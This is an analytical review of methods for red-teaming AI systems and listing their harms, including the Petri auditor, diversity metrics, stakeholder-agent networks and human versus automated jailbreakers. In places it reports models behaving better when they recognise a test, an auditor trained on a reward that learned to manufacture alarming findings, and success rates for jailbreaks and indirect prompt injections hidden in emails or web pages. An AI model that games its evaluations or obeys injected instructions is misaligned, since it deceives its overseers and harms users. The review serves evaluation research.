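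The researchers ran 100 rounds for each combination of target, scenario-writing model and strategy. The share of scenarios in which at least one agent behaved unsafely ranged from 7%, for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to 96%, for an open model from Mistral. For two of the targets, the model that wrote the scenarios changed which one looked safer. With Amazon's Nova Lite as the writer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed in 70% to 82% of scenarios and Amazon's Nova Pro in 24% to 33%. With DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed in 27% to 66% and Nova Pro in 50% to 70%. These results contradict the paper's claim that the order of the targets stayed the same whichever model wrote the scenarios.

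In every comparison, scenarios with several agents exposed unsafe behaviour more often than scenarios with one. The researchers suggest that agents may behave less safely when they interact. The scoring could also explain the difference, because a scenario counted as unsafe if any one of its agents was unsafe. If each agent had a 30% chance of failing and interaction had no effect, a scenario with three agents would still fail 66% of the time. Comparing failure rates per agent would help to separate the two explanations, but the published comparison is per scenario.

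Feedback from earlier rounds didn't always help the attacker. When DeepSeek R1 received past scenarios and scores, its success rate against Claude 3.7 fell from 47% to 27%. When it received successes and failures in separate lists, with instructions to imitate the successes, the rate rose to 66%.

### Auditors that play the user

The most widely used tool of this kind is probably Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported in May that a nonprofit had taken over Petri's development with the release of the current version, Petri 3.0. The move was partly intended to make the results credible to people outside Anthropic.

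Petri has an auditor, a target and a judge, all language models. The auditor writes the user's messages and the target's standing instructions, and it makes up the results when the target uses a tool, so no real code runs. A conversation can last 30 turns. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* gives the example of a user who is becoming manic and doesn't realise it. The user has been awake for two days and wants to empty their savings and drive to Nevada that night. If the target responds with a firm warning, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try a milder version, such as asking for help with a spontaneous road trip.

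After a rollback, only the auditor remembers the abandoned conversation. The auditor can therefore test whether the target stays cautious when the wording changes slightly, much as SAFE-Teen did by copying conversations. Rollbacks also create a problem for the judge, which reads all the branches. In the documentation's sample judgement, the target loses marks for helping despite the warning signs in the user's original message. If the rollback removed that message, the target never saw those signs, and its help with planning a road trip was not a failure.

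People choose the subject of each audit, and the auditor invents the details. An audit starts with a short instruction, often a paragraph. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 of these instructions, along with 38 qualities for the judge to score. Users can add their own instructions and qualities. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains how its researchers wrote 70 new instructions. They brainstormed ideas from real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues. They tried drafts on several models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily, then read the transcripts and revised the instructions if the auditor had gone off course. A paragraph leaves the auditor much more room than a finished request does, so Petri is less restricted than PersonaTeaming, but its audits still cover only subjects that the instruction writers thought of.

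As in the Replika study, the mix of scenarios affects the scores. For example, a model's average score for deception depends on how many scenarios give it a reason to deceive, and Anthropic calls that number "largely arbitrary". The scores are therefore mainly useful for comparing models on the same set of scenarios.

Long role-plays are also hard to keep believable, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. For version 2.0, Anthropic rewrote implausible scenarios and added a classifier that sends unrealistic messages back to the auditor before the target sees them. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47% in the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested. They also led some targets to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because the targets missed opportunities to misbehave that had become less obvious. A drop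 in bad behaviour after such changes may therefore mean only that the opportunities were harder to notice.

Version 3.0 has an add-on called Dish that tests a model with its real instructions and the software it normally runs in. In related work on coding tasks, Anthropic measured realism by showing a judge one audit transcript and one real transcript and counting how often it picked the audit as the real one. Giving the auditor real deployment materials made its audits more convincing.

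Training can also make auditors better at producing false alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor for how concerning its findings were, using a score taken from Petri. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings. They then planted hidden behaviours in the targets and rewarded the auditor for correct answers, and it learned to announce conclusions it hadn't established.

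Training worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same target and rewarded the better one. Rosu and Wang also had to include targets with nothing planted in them, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. Trained this way, the small model Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6.

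## How are breadth and specificity measured?

An exercise has breadth if it finds many kinds of harm and most of its findings don't fall into just one or two of them. Its findings are specific if they depend on the particular use of AI being examined and would not apply equally to any AI system. Researchers have no standard measure of either. The measures they use are easy to compute, but most can give a good score to a poor list of harms.

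### Counting harms and categories

The simplest measure of breadth is the number of harms left after the organisers remove duplicates. This number depends on how similar two harms must be to count as one, as the overlapping health risks on the companion chatbot's list showed. For example, three of the 27 risks that Fröhling and colleagues list for the AI toy are about poor critical thinking, and a stricter editor would merge them.

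Researchers can check a list of risks for repeats using embeddings, the vectors that represent a text's meaning. In one of Fröhling and colleagues' runs, merging two pairs of risks cut the list from 27 to 25, but the average cosine similarity between risks fell only from 0.342 to 0.336. The 27 risks make 351 pairs, so a couple of near-copies barely affect the average.

The similarities of individual pairs are more useful, but they give no obvious cut-off for merging. The two merged pairs had similarities of 0.88 and 0.75. Fröhling and colleagues kept both items in another pair, at 0.68: a decline in mental health that burdens healthcare, and a collapse of trust in mental health systems. Keeping both seems right, since either could happen without the other.

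Category coverage avoids some of this by sorting the harms into categories and counting how many categories have at least one. Fröhling and colleagues use six categories (political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal), and the toy's risks cover four of them. But a category counts as covered whether it has one risk or twenty, and the toy's economic category has only one.

### How evenly are the harms spread?

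Shannon diversity takes account of how many harms fall into each category. If p is the share of harms in a category, then

H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over all the categories. H is 0 when every harm is in one category. With k categories, its largest possible value is ln k, when each category has the same number of harms. Dividing H by ln k therefore gives a score from 0 to 1. (Fröhling and colleagues describe dividing by the number of categories, but their published scores match division by its logarithm.)

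For the toy, the model that sorted the risks put 21 under social, 3 under legal, 2 under technological and 1 under economic. The shares are 0.778, 0.111, 0.074 and 0.037, so

H = 0.195 + 0.244 + 0.193 + 0.122 = 0.754

and 0.754 / ln 6 = 0.42, the score that Fröhling and colleagues report. A more intuitive version is e to the power H, here about 2.1. The list is as varied as one spread evenly over roughly two categories.

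The political and environmental categories are empty and add nothing to H, but they still count towards the six in the denominator. The score is therefore very sensitive to how researchers draw the categories. In this table, the 27 risks never change:

| How the toy's risks are sorted | Risks in each category | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 21, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0.42 |
| Environmental merged with social | 21, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.47 |
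| Legal merged with social | 24, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0.26 |
| Social split into three equal categories | 7, 7, 7, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0.77 |
| Three social risks relabelled as political | 18, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0.60 |

Splitting the social category would be easy to justify, because it combines a child's friendships, schooling and emotional development. The six categories come from a framework that businesses use to survey their operating conditions, and it was not designed for sorting harms to people.

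The relabelling in the last row is plausible too. The toy's list includes "erosion of democratic discourse", weaker democratic participation, and international conflict, yet none of its risks was labelled political. Each risk could have only one category, even though the categories overlap. For example, the instructions put labour law under political and employment law under legal. A few debatable labels can therefore change the score by more than the difference between two products' scores.

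The score also doesn't depend on the length of the list, so 270 risks in the same proportions would still get 0.42. But very short lists are at a disadvantage. Three harms can fill at most three of six categories, so their score cannot exceed 0.61. This matters when researchers compare a long list from agents with a short one from people.

Scores from different studies are rarely comparable. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied Shannon diversity to the harms that 45 people named, but it used 17 types of harm and did not divide by the maximum. Its three groups scored 2.33, 2.93 and 3.70. The last two scores exceed 2.83, the maximum for 17 types with natural logarithms, so the paper must have used base-2 logarithms, for which the maximum is 4.09. Dividing by that gives 0.57, 0.72 and 0.91. Even these figures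 can't be compared with the toy example's 0.42, because the same harms can score very differently when the categories are narrower and more numerous.

The two people who sorted those harms often disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44. Unreliable sorting can make a list look broader than it is, because random mistakes tend to move harms from the fullest category into emptier ones. But if the mistakes were equally common in all three groups, they would not explain why the groups differed.

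### When more runs stop finding new harms

When Fröhling and colleagues pooled their 30 runs, the number of unique risks rose, then began to level off after about 20 runs. This leveling off is called saturation, and interviewers use a similar test to decide when they have spoken to enough people. The mix of categories was also stable, with an average similarity of more than 0.95 between runs.

The second result, a similarity above 0.95 between runs for one product, is weak evidence that the runs found the same harms. Similarity here is again the cosine between two vectors, this time made up of the share of risks in each category. The published counts for the toy and the companion chatbot have a similarity of 0.99, although these are different products with different lists of risks. Social risks dominate both lists, which is enough to make the vectors point in nearly the same direction.

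The levelling off is more informative, but mainly about the generator. Every run used the same model, the same six attitudes and the same prompts, so new harms may stop appearing because this setup has run out of ideas, even if many harms remain undiscovered. In this case, none of the agents' published risks for any of the four products was environmental, yet a specialist who reviewed the toy's list raised the waste from mass-produced electronic toys. Another twenty runs would probably not have found that harm, because the agents weren't gradually getting closer to it.

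The curve also flattens sooner under a looser rule for removing duplicates, because more new entries count as matches as the pooled list grows. A better test of saturation would be to change the model, personas or prompts after the curve flattens and see whether the count starts rising again. Fröhling and colleagues tried three models but compared only the amount and general themes of the output, not how many risks each model found that the others had missed.

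Ecologists have a more formal way to estimate what a survey has missed. An unseen-species estimator uses the number of rare species in the sample, on the reasoning that if many species turned up only once, others probably escaped by chance. One of the best known, due to Anne Chao, is

estimated total = S + f₁² / (2f₂)

where S is the number of species seen, f₁ is the number seen exactly once and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. Suppose that 30 runs produced 120 distinct risks, 20 of them in only one run and 10 in exactly two. The estimate would be 120 + 400/20 = 140, so about 20 risks would still be missing.

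None of the studies of harm lists discussed here uses such an estimator, though 30 runs would be enough data for one. It would be a better guide than judging by eye where a curve flattens, but it would estimate only how many risks this generator would eventually produce. The method assumes that the survey could have caught every species it is trying to count, so the estimate leaves out any harm that the model never proposes, however many runs are added.

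### Varied wording and varied harm

Researchers usually measure the breadth of attack prompts by comparing their words. Deng and colleagues used a diversity score of 1 minus Self-BLEU, which is based on the individual words that prompts share.

Diversity scores based on word overlap can misrepresent how varied the requested harms are. In a made-up example, "How can I frighten my neighbour?" and "How can I defraud my neighbour?" are requests for different harms, but they share five of their six words, so their overlap is 0.83 and their diversity is only 0.17. "How can I frighten my neighbour?" and "Suggest ways of scaring someone next door" are requests for the same harm, but they have no words in common, so their diversity is 1.

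This affects the comparison of personas. When every prompt comes from the same stay-at-home mother, repeated phrases describing her lower the score even if the requests vary. Generated personas raise the score by introducing new vocabulary each time, even if the requests don't vary.

Deng and colleagues also used embeddings to measure how far each attack had moved from its starting request. Embeddings handle paraphrase better, but they represent a text's setting as well as its purpose. Changing the setting of a request for illegal alcohol to the 1920s would move its embedding some distance from the original's without changing what the attacker wants.

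Another analysis in the same paper looked for the words that most distinguished successful attacks from failures. For RainbowPlus without personas, six of the top ten terms referred to the past, including "historical figures", "prohibition" and "era". This suggests that many successes relied on one trick, which a diversity score for the whole set of prompts would not reveal. Comparing the target's responses would be more useful, because two very different prompts that extract the same dangerous instructions have exposed only one failure.

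Text length can also distort measures of wording. Zhao and colleagues had language models write short stories about healthcare AI and scored each story's variety by multiplying the share of its word sequences that were unique by 1 plus the natural logarithm of its word count. With five-word sequences, their baseline stories from GPT-4o scored 5.80 and stories from their own method with Llama 3 scored 6.17. Almost every five-word sequence in a short story is unique, so the share is close to 1 and the score depends mostly on length. The stories averaged 122 and 179 words, which would give scores of 5.80 and 6.19 if every sequence were unique, so nearly all of the apparent gain in variety comes from the stories being longer.

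### Recall against a human list

Another approach is to have people make a list independently and see how much of it the agents reproduce:

recall = human harms that match at least one agent harm / all human harms

Zhou and colleagues compared the risks from their systems with 244 risks of companion chatbots that 45 AI practitioners identified in eight workshops. The practitioners started without any suggestions. For each of the practitioners' risks, Zhou and colleagues used embeddings to find the five most similar risks from the systems, then checked by hand whether any of the five had the same meaning. They found a match for 108 of the 244, a recall of 44%.

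This figure seems to cover the combined output of all the systems tested, so the recall of any single system was probably lower. The matching rule could also have raised or lowered the figure. One agent risk could match several human risks, so a vague entry such as "privacy problems" might account for several of the 108, but a true match that ranked sixth by similarity would have been missed.

Recall doesn't depend on a set of categories. But it uses the human list as the standard, and people in a workshop also repeat themselves, miss things and suggest harms that may never happen. It also doesn't count harms that only the agents found, even though finding those harms is the main reason to use agents.

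That limitation also seems to affect Zhou and colleagues' other results. They report using the matched risks to evaluate quality. If so, a harm that no practitioner had raised was never rated for novelty.

### Rating specificity

Software can count and sort harms, but specificity usually requires people to read them. Fröhling and colleagues asked experts how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, with three statements about each risk:

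- There is a clear connection between the AI use and the risk.
- It is plausible to assume that the risk follows from the AI use.
- The risk is present only in this specific AI use.

The appendix calls the first of these "plausibility" and the second "connectivity", apparently by mistake. A bigger problem is that the three statements describe different things. For example, a griefbot could leak a dead relative's private messages. The connection is clear and the risk is plausible, but any service that stores private messages could leak them. One of the specialists Fröhling and colleagues interviewed set aside a data breach for this reason, saying "it's anything with AI". In the experts' ratings of the toy's risks, the first two statements averaged 3.92 and 3.81, and the third only 3.02. Averaging all three would make a generic list look fairly specific.

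The third statement is closest to what specificity should mean, but it is too strict. Emotional dependence is a central risk of companion chatbots, yet a careful rater would have to disagree that it is present only in them, because it is also a risk of griefbots. Asking whether a risk is much greater for this use than for most AI systems would avoid penalising emotional dependence.

Fröhling and colleagues rated novelty and detail separately, and both are easily confused with specificity. Detail meant having enough information to inform concrete policies or decisions. A long account of how a data breach unfolds can be detailed but still generic. "A child tells only the toy about abuse" has little detail, but it is clearly specific to this toy and a few similar products.

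Raters judged a risk's novelty using three statements: they had not heard of it, it was imaginative or surprising, and people do not think about it much. As Fröhling and colleagues acknowledge, the answers depend on what the rater already knows. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the parent agent's warning about over-reliance got the highest possible novelty score, although that harm was already in the literature.

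The two studies come from overlapping teams, but their rubrics differ:

| Quality | Fröhling and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clear connection to the use | 1 to 5, part of specificity | No separate rating |
| Plausibility | 1 to 5, part of specificity | 1 to 5, separate |
| Found only in this use | 1 to 5, part of specificity | 1 to 3, called uniqueness |
| Novelty | Three statements, 1 to 5 | One rating, 1 to 3 |
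| Enough detail for decisions | 1 to 5 | No separate rating |

Zhou and colleagues converted all their ratings to a five-point scale, then averaged the ratings for plausibility, likelihood, uniqueness, usability and severity into a "combined score". Uniqueness is only a fifth of this score, so a familiar risk that could apply to any chatbot can still score very highly if it is likely, serious and clearly written.

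Novelty, which the paper reports separately, had a slight negative correlation with uniqueness, so the more surprising risks were, if anything, a little less specific to companion chatbots. Average novelty can't measure the diversity of the risks, although the paper describes it as reflecting that, because raters scored one risk at a time. Ten copies of the same surprising risk would have a high average novelty score.

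### Why a broad list can be generic

A list with one harm in each of the six categories has full coverage and a Shannon score of 1, even if someone could write it without knowing anything about the product. For example, this list would fit a griefbot, a toy or a tool for filling in tax returns: regulators fall behind, workers lose their jobs, people come to rely on technology, hackers break in, data centres use too much energy, and nobody knows who is liable.

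Conversely, a child-protection specialist might list ten different ways the toy could mishandle a child's report of abuse. All ten could be specific, serious and new to the manufacturer, but they would probably all count as social, so the list would score 0.

Fröhling and colleagues' results show some of the same tension. Of their four AI uses, the toy had the lowest diversity score, 0.42, and the highest rating for risks found only in that use, 3.02. The death app had the highest diversity score, 0.76, but a lower rating (2.78 in the main results and 2.87 in an appendix). Four uses are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ from one another. Still, entries such as "market consolidation occurs" and "fragmented and inconsistent international regulations" would help to fill the economic, political and legal categories, though they could describe almost any new industry.

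Researchers could combine breadth and specificity by counting only the categories that contain at least one harm that raters consider specific to the use. The six generic harms above would add nothing to this count, and neither would a stock sentence about energy or regulation. None of these studies reports this count, although Fröhling and colleagues collected both the categories and the ratings needed to calculate it.

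## Do agents in discussion find more than one model asked alone?

Fröhling and colleagues' six agents never saw one another's answers, so they couldn't get ideas from each other. Zhou and colleagues had agents read some of the risks other agents had written before writing their own. They report that this produced better and more novel risks than asking a single model or a group of agents working separately. But their scoring method can't show that the agents found harms people had missed, and most of the improvement came with adding stakeholders, not with letting them read one another's risks.

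### Linking the agents

The system starts with a few roles. A language model plays each one and recommends further stakeholders. These recommendations also determine which agents receive which risks. If the engineer agent names the product manager, the product manager agent receives the risks the engineer agent identified.

Zhou and colleagues compared three ways of arranging the links between roles. In a hierarchical network, risks travel only from roles with more authority to roles with less. A random network links arbitrary pairs of roles. The third arrangement is based on small-world networks. *Rethinking Multi-Agent Intelligence Through the Lens of Small-World Networks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines these as networks in which a member's neighbours tend to be linked to each other and any two members are only a few steps apart. Friendships often form such a network, since most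 of a person's friends know one another, and one friend who has moved abroad can connect them to a distant circle.

Designers usually build a small-world network by adding a few long-distance shortcuts to a network of local links. Zhou and colleagues instead kept the strongest links that the recommendations had produced, and don't report how clustered the result was or how many steps separated its members. Their comparison with the random network therefore mainly tests whether agents do better hearing from related roles than from arbitrary ones.

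In each round, an agent receives the risks that the agents linked to it wrote in the previous round, then writes its own. Between rounds, a moderator agent removes duplicates, with instructions to keep minority views. The researchers also removed every loop from the network, so information flows in only one direction, unlike in a typical discussion. If the product manager reads the engineer's risks, the engineer never receives the product manager's response, even through a third agent.

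### Ranking a risk by who raised it

The system then ranks the risks by the network position of the agents that raised them. Degree centrality counts an agent's links, and betweenness centrality measures how often an agent lies on the shortest route between two others.

Suppose an engineer, a designer and a product manager all talk to one another. The product manager also talks to a parent, and the parent talks to a teacher.

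| Person | Talks to | Degree | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Designer, product manager | 2 | 0 |
| Designer | Engineer, product manager | 2 | 0 |
| Product manager | Engineer, designer, parent | 3 | 4 |
| Parent | Product manager, teacher | 2 | 3 |
| Teacher | Parent | 1 | 0 |

The engineer, the designer and the product manager can reach the teacher only through the parent, so the parent's betweenness is 3. The engineer has just as many links as the parent but a betweenness of 0, because nobody needs the engineer to reach anyone else. (In the real system the links are one-way, so the routes have to follow them.)

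A risk's score is the sum of the scores of everyone who raised it. If the engineer and the designer both name data breaches, that risk scores 4 by degree and 0 by betweenness. If only the parent names over-reliance, it scores 2 by degree and 3 by betweenness. Data breaches therefore rank first by degree, while over-reliance ranks first by betweenness.

The ranking uses betweenness because someone who connects two groups may notice problems that neither sees. But the ranking doesn't depend on what the risk is, so a foolish suggestion from the parent would rank as high as a good one. An agent's position also depends on which roles the model happened to recommend, not on who talks to whom in real life.

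### Results for a companion chatbot

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on a companion chatbot. This table gives their combined score, here called quality, and their novelty score, both on a five-point scale. All the networks in it started with five common roles and added more through recommendations:

| System | Quality | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| One model, asked once | 3.29 | 2.32 |
| Unlinked agents | 3.72 | 2.98 |
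| Hierarchical network | 3.73 | 2.95 |
| Random network, ranked by degree | 3.90 | 3.05 |
| Random network, ranked by betweenness | 3.78 | 3.22 |
| Small-world network, ranked by degree | 4.05 | 3.18 |
| Small-world network, ranked by betweenness | 3.99 | 3.48 |

Ranking the small-world network's risks by betweenness instead of degree raised novelty from 3.18 to 3.48. The ranking only selects from risks that the agents have already written, so this gain isn't an effect of discussion. If the researchers stretched the experts' three-point novelty scale evenly to five points, the gain of 0.30 was only 0.15 on the original scale.

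The hierarchical network did no better than unlinked agents. Zhou and colleagues suggest that agents playing middle managers toned down end users' more radical concerns before these reached the centre. But their hierarchy passes risks downwards, so end users' concerns would not have gone through middle managers. If the hierarchy did reduce novelty, it is more likely because end users read the risks written by management before writing their own.

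The researchers describe the small-world network as significantly better than the baselines, but they report no significance tests and don't say how many times they ran each system. Differences of about 0.1 could easily be due to chance.

### What did the experts rate?

Zhou and colleagues used only matched risks in their evaluation. Of the practitioners' 244 risks, 108 matched one of the systems' risks. It is less clear whether the experts rated the practitioners' or the agents' versions of those risks.

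The experts probably rated the practitioners' risks rather than the agents'. Zhou and colleagues introduce their rating scheme as a way to evaluate practitioners' risks, and they took the workshops from *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, in which five experts rated every workshop risk on the same qualities. An agent's risk would then have received the score of the practitioner's risk it matched. But Zhou and colleagues give novelty scores for individual agents' risks in one chart, and in another they describe the exercise as evaluating system-generated risks, so the experts may have rated the agents' wording directly.

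Either way, a risk that no practitioner had thought of received no score, whether it was excellent or absurd. The novelty figures therefore cannot show that the network discovered anything beyond the practitioners' list. The scoring may also make the systems' output look more plausible than it is, because absurd risks are unlikely to match anything on that list.

The novelty scores may still show that the best network reproduced more of the imaginative ideas on the human list, while the single model mostly reproduced the mundane ones. In the original workshop study, the chatbot risks averaged about 1.8 out of 3 for novelty, equivalent to about 2.6 on a five-point scale. The single model scored 2.32 and the best network scored 3.48. These scores support the comparison only if each generated risk was given the score of the workshop risk it matched. Such a network would be useful to an organisation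 that can't hold workshops. But Zhou and colleagues don't report how many matches each system had, so the 3.48 could be an average of only a few risks.

The human list may also contain some of a model's ideas. Zhou and colleagues say they used eight workshops in which participants started from a blank slate. But the original study's design implies that it held eleven workshops on the chatbot and gave participants an AI assistant in at least five of them, so any eight would include at least two with the assistant. The effect is probably modest, because fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI.

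A better test of discovery would give experts lists of equal length from every system, including the unmatched risks, without revealing which system wrote each list. Zhou and colleagues ran a second study, with 11 teams of people, but it tested whether the network's risks help people think of risks of their own.

### More stakeholders or better links?

The single model answered one prompt. A network of 30 agents working for three rounds would make 90 calls to the model, giving it many more chances to produce something a practitioner had said. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many calls each system made, how many agents the unlinked group had, or which language model they used. The unlinked agents may not have worked separately, because the paper describes them as interacting over several turns.

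The appendix does give scores for networks with different sets of roles, which helps to separate the effect of the links from the effect of the stakeholders. These are the scores for quality and novelty when the system ranked risks by degree:

| Roles | Random network | Small-world network |
|---|---|---|
| 5 fixed roles | 3.14 and 2.33 | 3.26 and 2.17 |
| 30 fixed roles | 3.58 and 2.86 | 3.78 and 2.95 |
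| 5 roles plus recommendations | 3.90 and 3.05 | 4.05 and 3.18 |
| 30 roles plus recommendations | 3.82 and 3.10 | 4.01 and 3.22 |

The small-world network did slightly worse than one model asked once when it had five fixed roles, and about as well as the unlinked agents when it had 30. It did better only when the model could recommend more stakeholders. Adding recommendations to the five roles raised the small-world network's quality by 0.79 and its novelty by 1.01. Switching from a random network to a small-world one, with the same starting roles and recommendations, raised quality by only 0.15 and novelty by only 0.13.

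The most useful comparison, with unlinked agents playing the full expanded set of stakeholders, is missing. If those agents also scored about 4 for quality, the links would have added almost nothing, and an organisation could get the same benefit by asking a model to list many stakeholders and then answer questions as each one.

### Discussion against repeated sampling

Other researchers have made more careful comparisons, mostly using questions with one correct answer. A fair baseline for discussion in these comparisons is repeated sampling, which means asking one model the same question several times independently and taking the most common answer.

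Equal numbers of calls don't guarantee equal cost, because agents in a discussion also have to read one another's answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for the number of independent answers that would use as much text as a debate:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

K is the number of agents, T the number of rounds, and r the answer's share of the combined length of prompt and answer. Five agents debating for two rounds make ten calls. If prompts and answers are equally long, r is 0.5 and k is 10 + 5 × 4 × 0.5 = 20, so a fair comparison would give the single model 20 attempts.

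Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined nine studies containing 123 comparisons in which a team of agents had beaten a single answer. In 53 of these, the team had no advantage over repeated sampling. A 2025 experiment by Choi and colleagues shows how this happens. Single answers were correct 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate between five agents raised this to 71.5%. But a majority vote of the five agents' first answers, before any of them had read the others', was correct 74.7% of the time, so the debate looked helpful only because it started with five attempts instead of one.

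Other papers report similar results. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), which covers 23 small models, three agents debating for three rounds beat a single answer by 3 to 7 percentage points on three of four tests. All three gains disappeared when the debates were compared with nine independent answers, even though the debates used 3.4 times as much text. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate did slightly better than voting on average. In one of the worst cases in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), debate lowered a small model's score on hard arithmetic from 24.7% to 20.7%, while having the model correct its own work raised it to 48.3%.

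There is a theoretical reason to expect little from discussion between copies of a model. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if all the agents have the same information, their messages can't add information about the answer. An agent playing an engineer and one playing a parent are the same model with the same description of the chatbot, so neither has facts that the other lacks. In a real workshop, a parent may know things that no engineer does. But the proof assumes an ideal reader, and a real model doesn't recall everything it has learned at once, so one agent's risk about bedtime could prompt another to write a risk about sleep that it would not otherwise have written.

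### Open-ended ideas

A harm list has no single correct answer, and a majority vote would discard the unusual risks that organisers hope to find. The equivalent of repeated sampling is to ask a model many times, pool the lists and remove duplicates. This may be a weak baseline, because a model often repeats the same ideas. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), asking GPT-4o for one product idea in each of many separate sessions sharply reduced the variety of its ideas. A fairer comparison for a network of agents would be one long session in which a single model is given its own list and has to keep adding to it.

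Some of the better evidence that discussion helps comes from *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Five people rated ideas for six problems, such as reducing plastic waste, without knowing where each idea came from. The researchers tried three model settings both alone and in teams, and in all three the best team's ideas scored higher for creativity than the single agent's. With GPT-4.1, the team scored 0.298 and the single agent 0.253. However, the researchers chose the best of several team arrangements for each model, which gives the teams an advantage.

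The benefit of discussion also shrank as models reasoned more on their own. The choice of discussion format changed GPT-4.1's score by up to 0.096, but that of the reasoning model o3 by only 0.023 at its high setting. The best current models are well ahead of o3, so they may gain even less from discussion.

In the same experiments, giving GPT-4.1 agents different personas made their ideas less novel but more useful, and teams of six did no better than teams of three. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that more roles brought more novelty. The tasks differ, though, because raters judged the creativity of each idea, while a list of harms can benefit from every extra agent that adds one new item. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) came closer to Zhou and colleagues' result, finding that more agents, longer dialogues and more varied personas each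 made research ideas more diverse.

### When agents start to agree

Reading other agents' answers can also narrow a group's ideas. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents write more than 10,000 research proposals. Their diversity score estimates how many different ideas a set of proposals contains, counting near-duplicates as less than one idea each. Increasing the group from three agents to seven raised the score only from about 3.1 to 3.3. In another comparison, agents playing junior researchers of equal status scored 8.1, while agents playing experts from different fields scored 4.7. The experts are more like Zhou and colleagues' stakeholders.

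Variety was highest at the start when agents wrote down their ideas before reading anyone else's. Splitting agents into subgroups kept them criticising one another for longer, which gives some support to the idea of clusters in a small-world network.

Ann, Liu and Tan (2026), in *The Interaction Tax*, found that agents' solutions to optimisation problems became more alike after the agents exchanged full answers once. The exchange hurt teams of different models, which had more variety to lose, but slightly helped teams of identical models. Zhou and colleagues appear to have used identical models, so their agents may have had little variety to lose. Ann and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to open-ended tasks.

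There is also little evidence that it matters which agents are linked to which. When Wang, Li and colleagues tried a small-world network in debates between eight agents, accuracy was almost the same as with other arrangements, but the agents moved towards agreement more steadily. Steadier agreement helps when a question has one right answer, but probably not when the aim is to find unusual harms.

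Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small models changed their confidence in a claim after receiving another agent's view, then used the results to simulate populations of 10,000 agents. The arrangement of links between agents explained almost none of the differences in the populations' final confidence. Those differences depended on each model's tendency to shift its confidence in one direction and on the wording of the messages. Populations simulated from four of the eight models became confident in false claims.

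Those agents exchanged opinions about a single claim, not lists of risks, but similar drift could affect Zhou and colleagues' ranking. A risk's score is the sum of the scores of all the agents that raised it, so an agent that merely repeats a neighbour's risk can push it up the list. Counting only the agents that named a risk before reading other agents' lists would avoid this.

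## How do simulated attackers compare with human red-teamers?

Studies that compare simulated attackers with people usually measure whose attacks succeed more often on goals the researchers chose in advance. These success rates don't show whether people and models find different harms, or whether either finds harms the researchers hadn't listed.

### Who succeeds more often?

In 2024, experienced people had a clear lead. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) is about jailbreaks, attempts to get a model to do something that its safety training should make it refuse. People succeeded on more than 70% of HarmBench requests against defences with single-digit rates for automated attacks. But the people could talk to the model for as many turns as they liked, while the automated attacks had one turn. The study also compared two defences and found that people had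 more success against the one that had held up better to automated attacks. (The automated figures for that defence came from the paper that introduced it, so this comparison is rough.)

By 2025, model attackers had caught up with human red-teamers on at least one target, GPT-4o. The data company Scale AI first reported success rates of 93% and 91% for two model attackers and 98% for human red-teamers. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the same work, reports 97.5% for an attacker built on Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 and describes this as matching expert humans. The best model attacker succeeded only 60.5% of the time against Sonnet 3.5, which was better defended. Strategies written by experienced red-teamers helped the model attackers most against Sonnet 3.5, so the models' results are partly due to human work.

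*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compares people who typed every message by hand with people who ran a program to send messages for them. The puzzles mostly involved extracting a secret from a protected model. Automated approaches solved 69.5% of the puzzles they were tried on, and manual approaches solved 47.6%. But in more than half of the automated cases, the person had also worked by hand. Automated sessions averaged about 470 attempts and manual ones eight, and people who can write such a program are probably more skilled to begin with. The gap therefore reflects skill, persistence and the use of a program, and doesn't show the effect of replacing the person with a simulated attacker.

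OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a post about an attacker model of the same name, reports the largest gap between simulated and human attackers. The attacks were indirect prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent will read. OpenAI recreated the scenarios from a public competition and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1, which human competitors had also attacked. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for humans.

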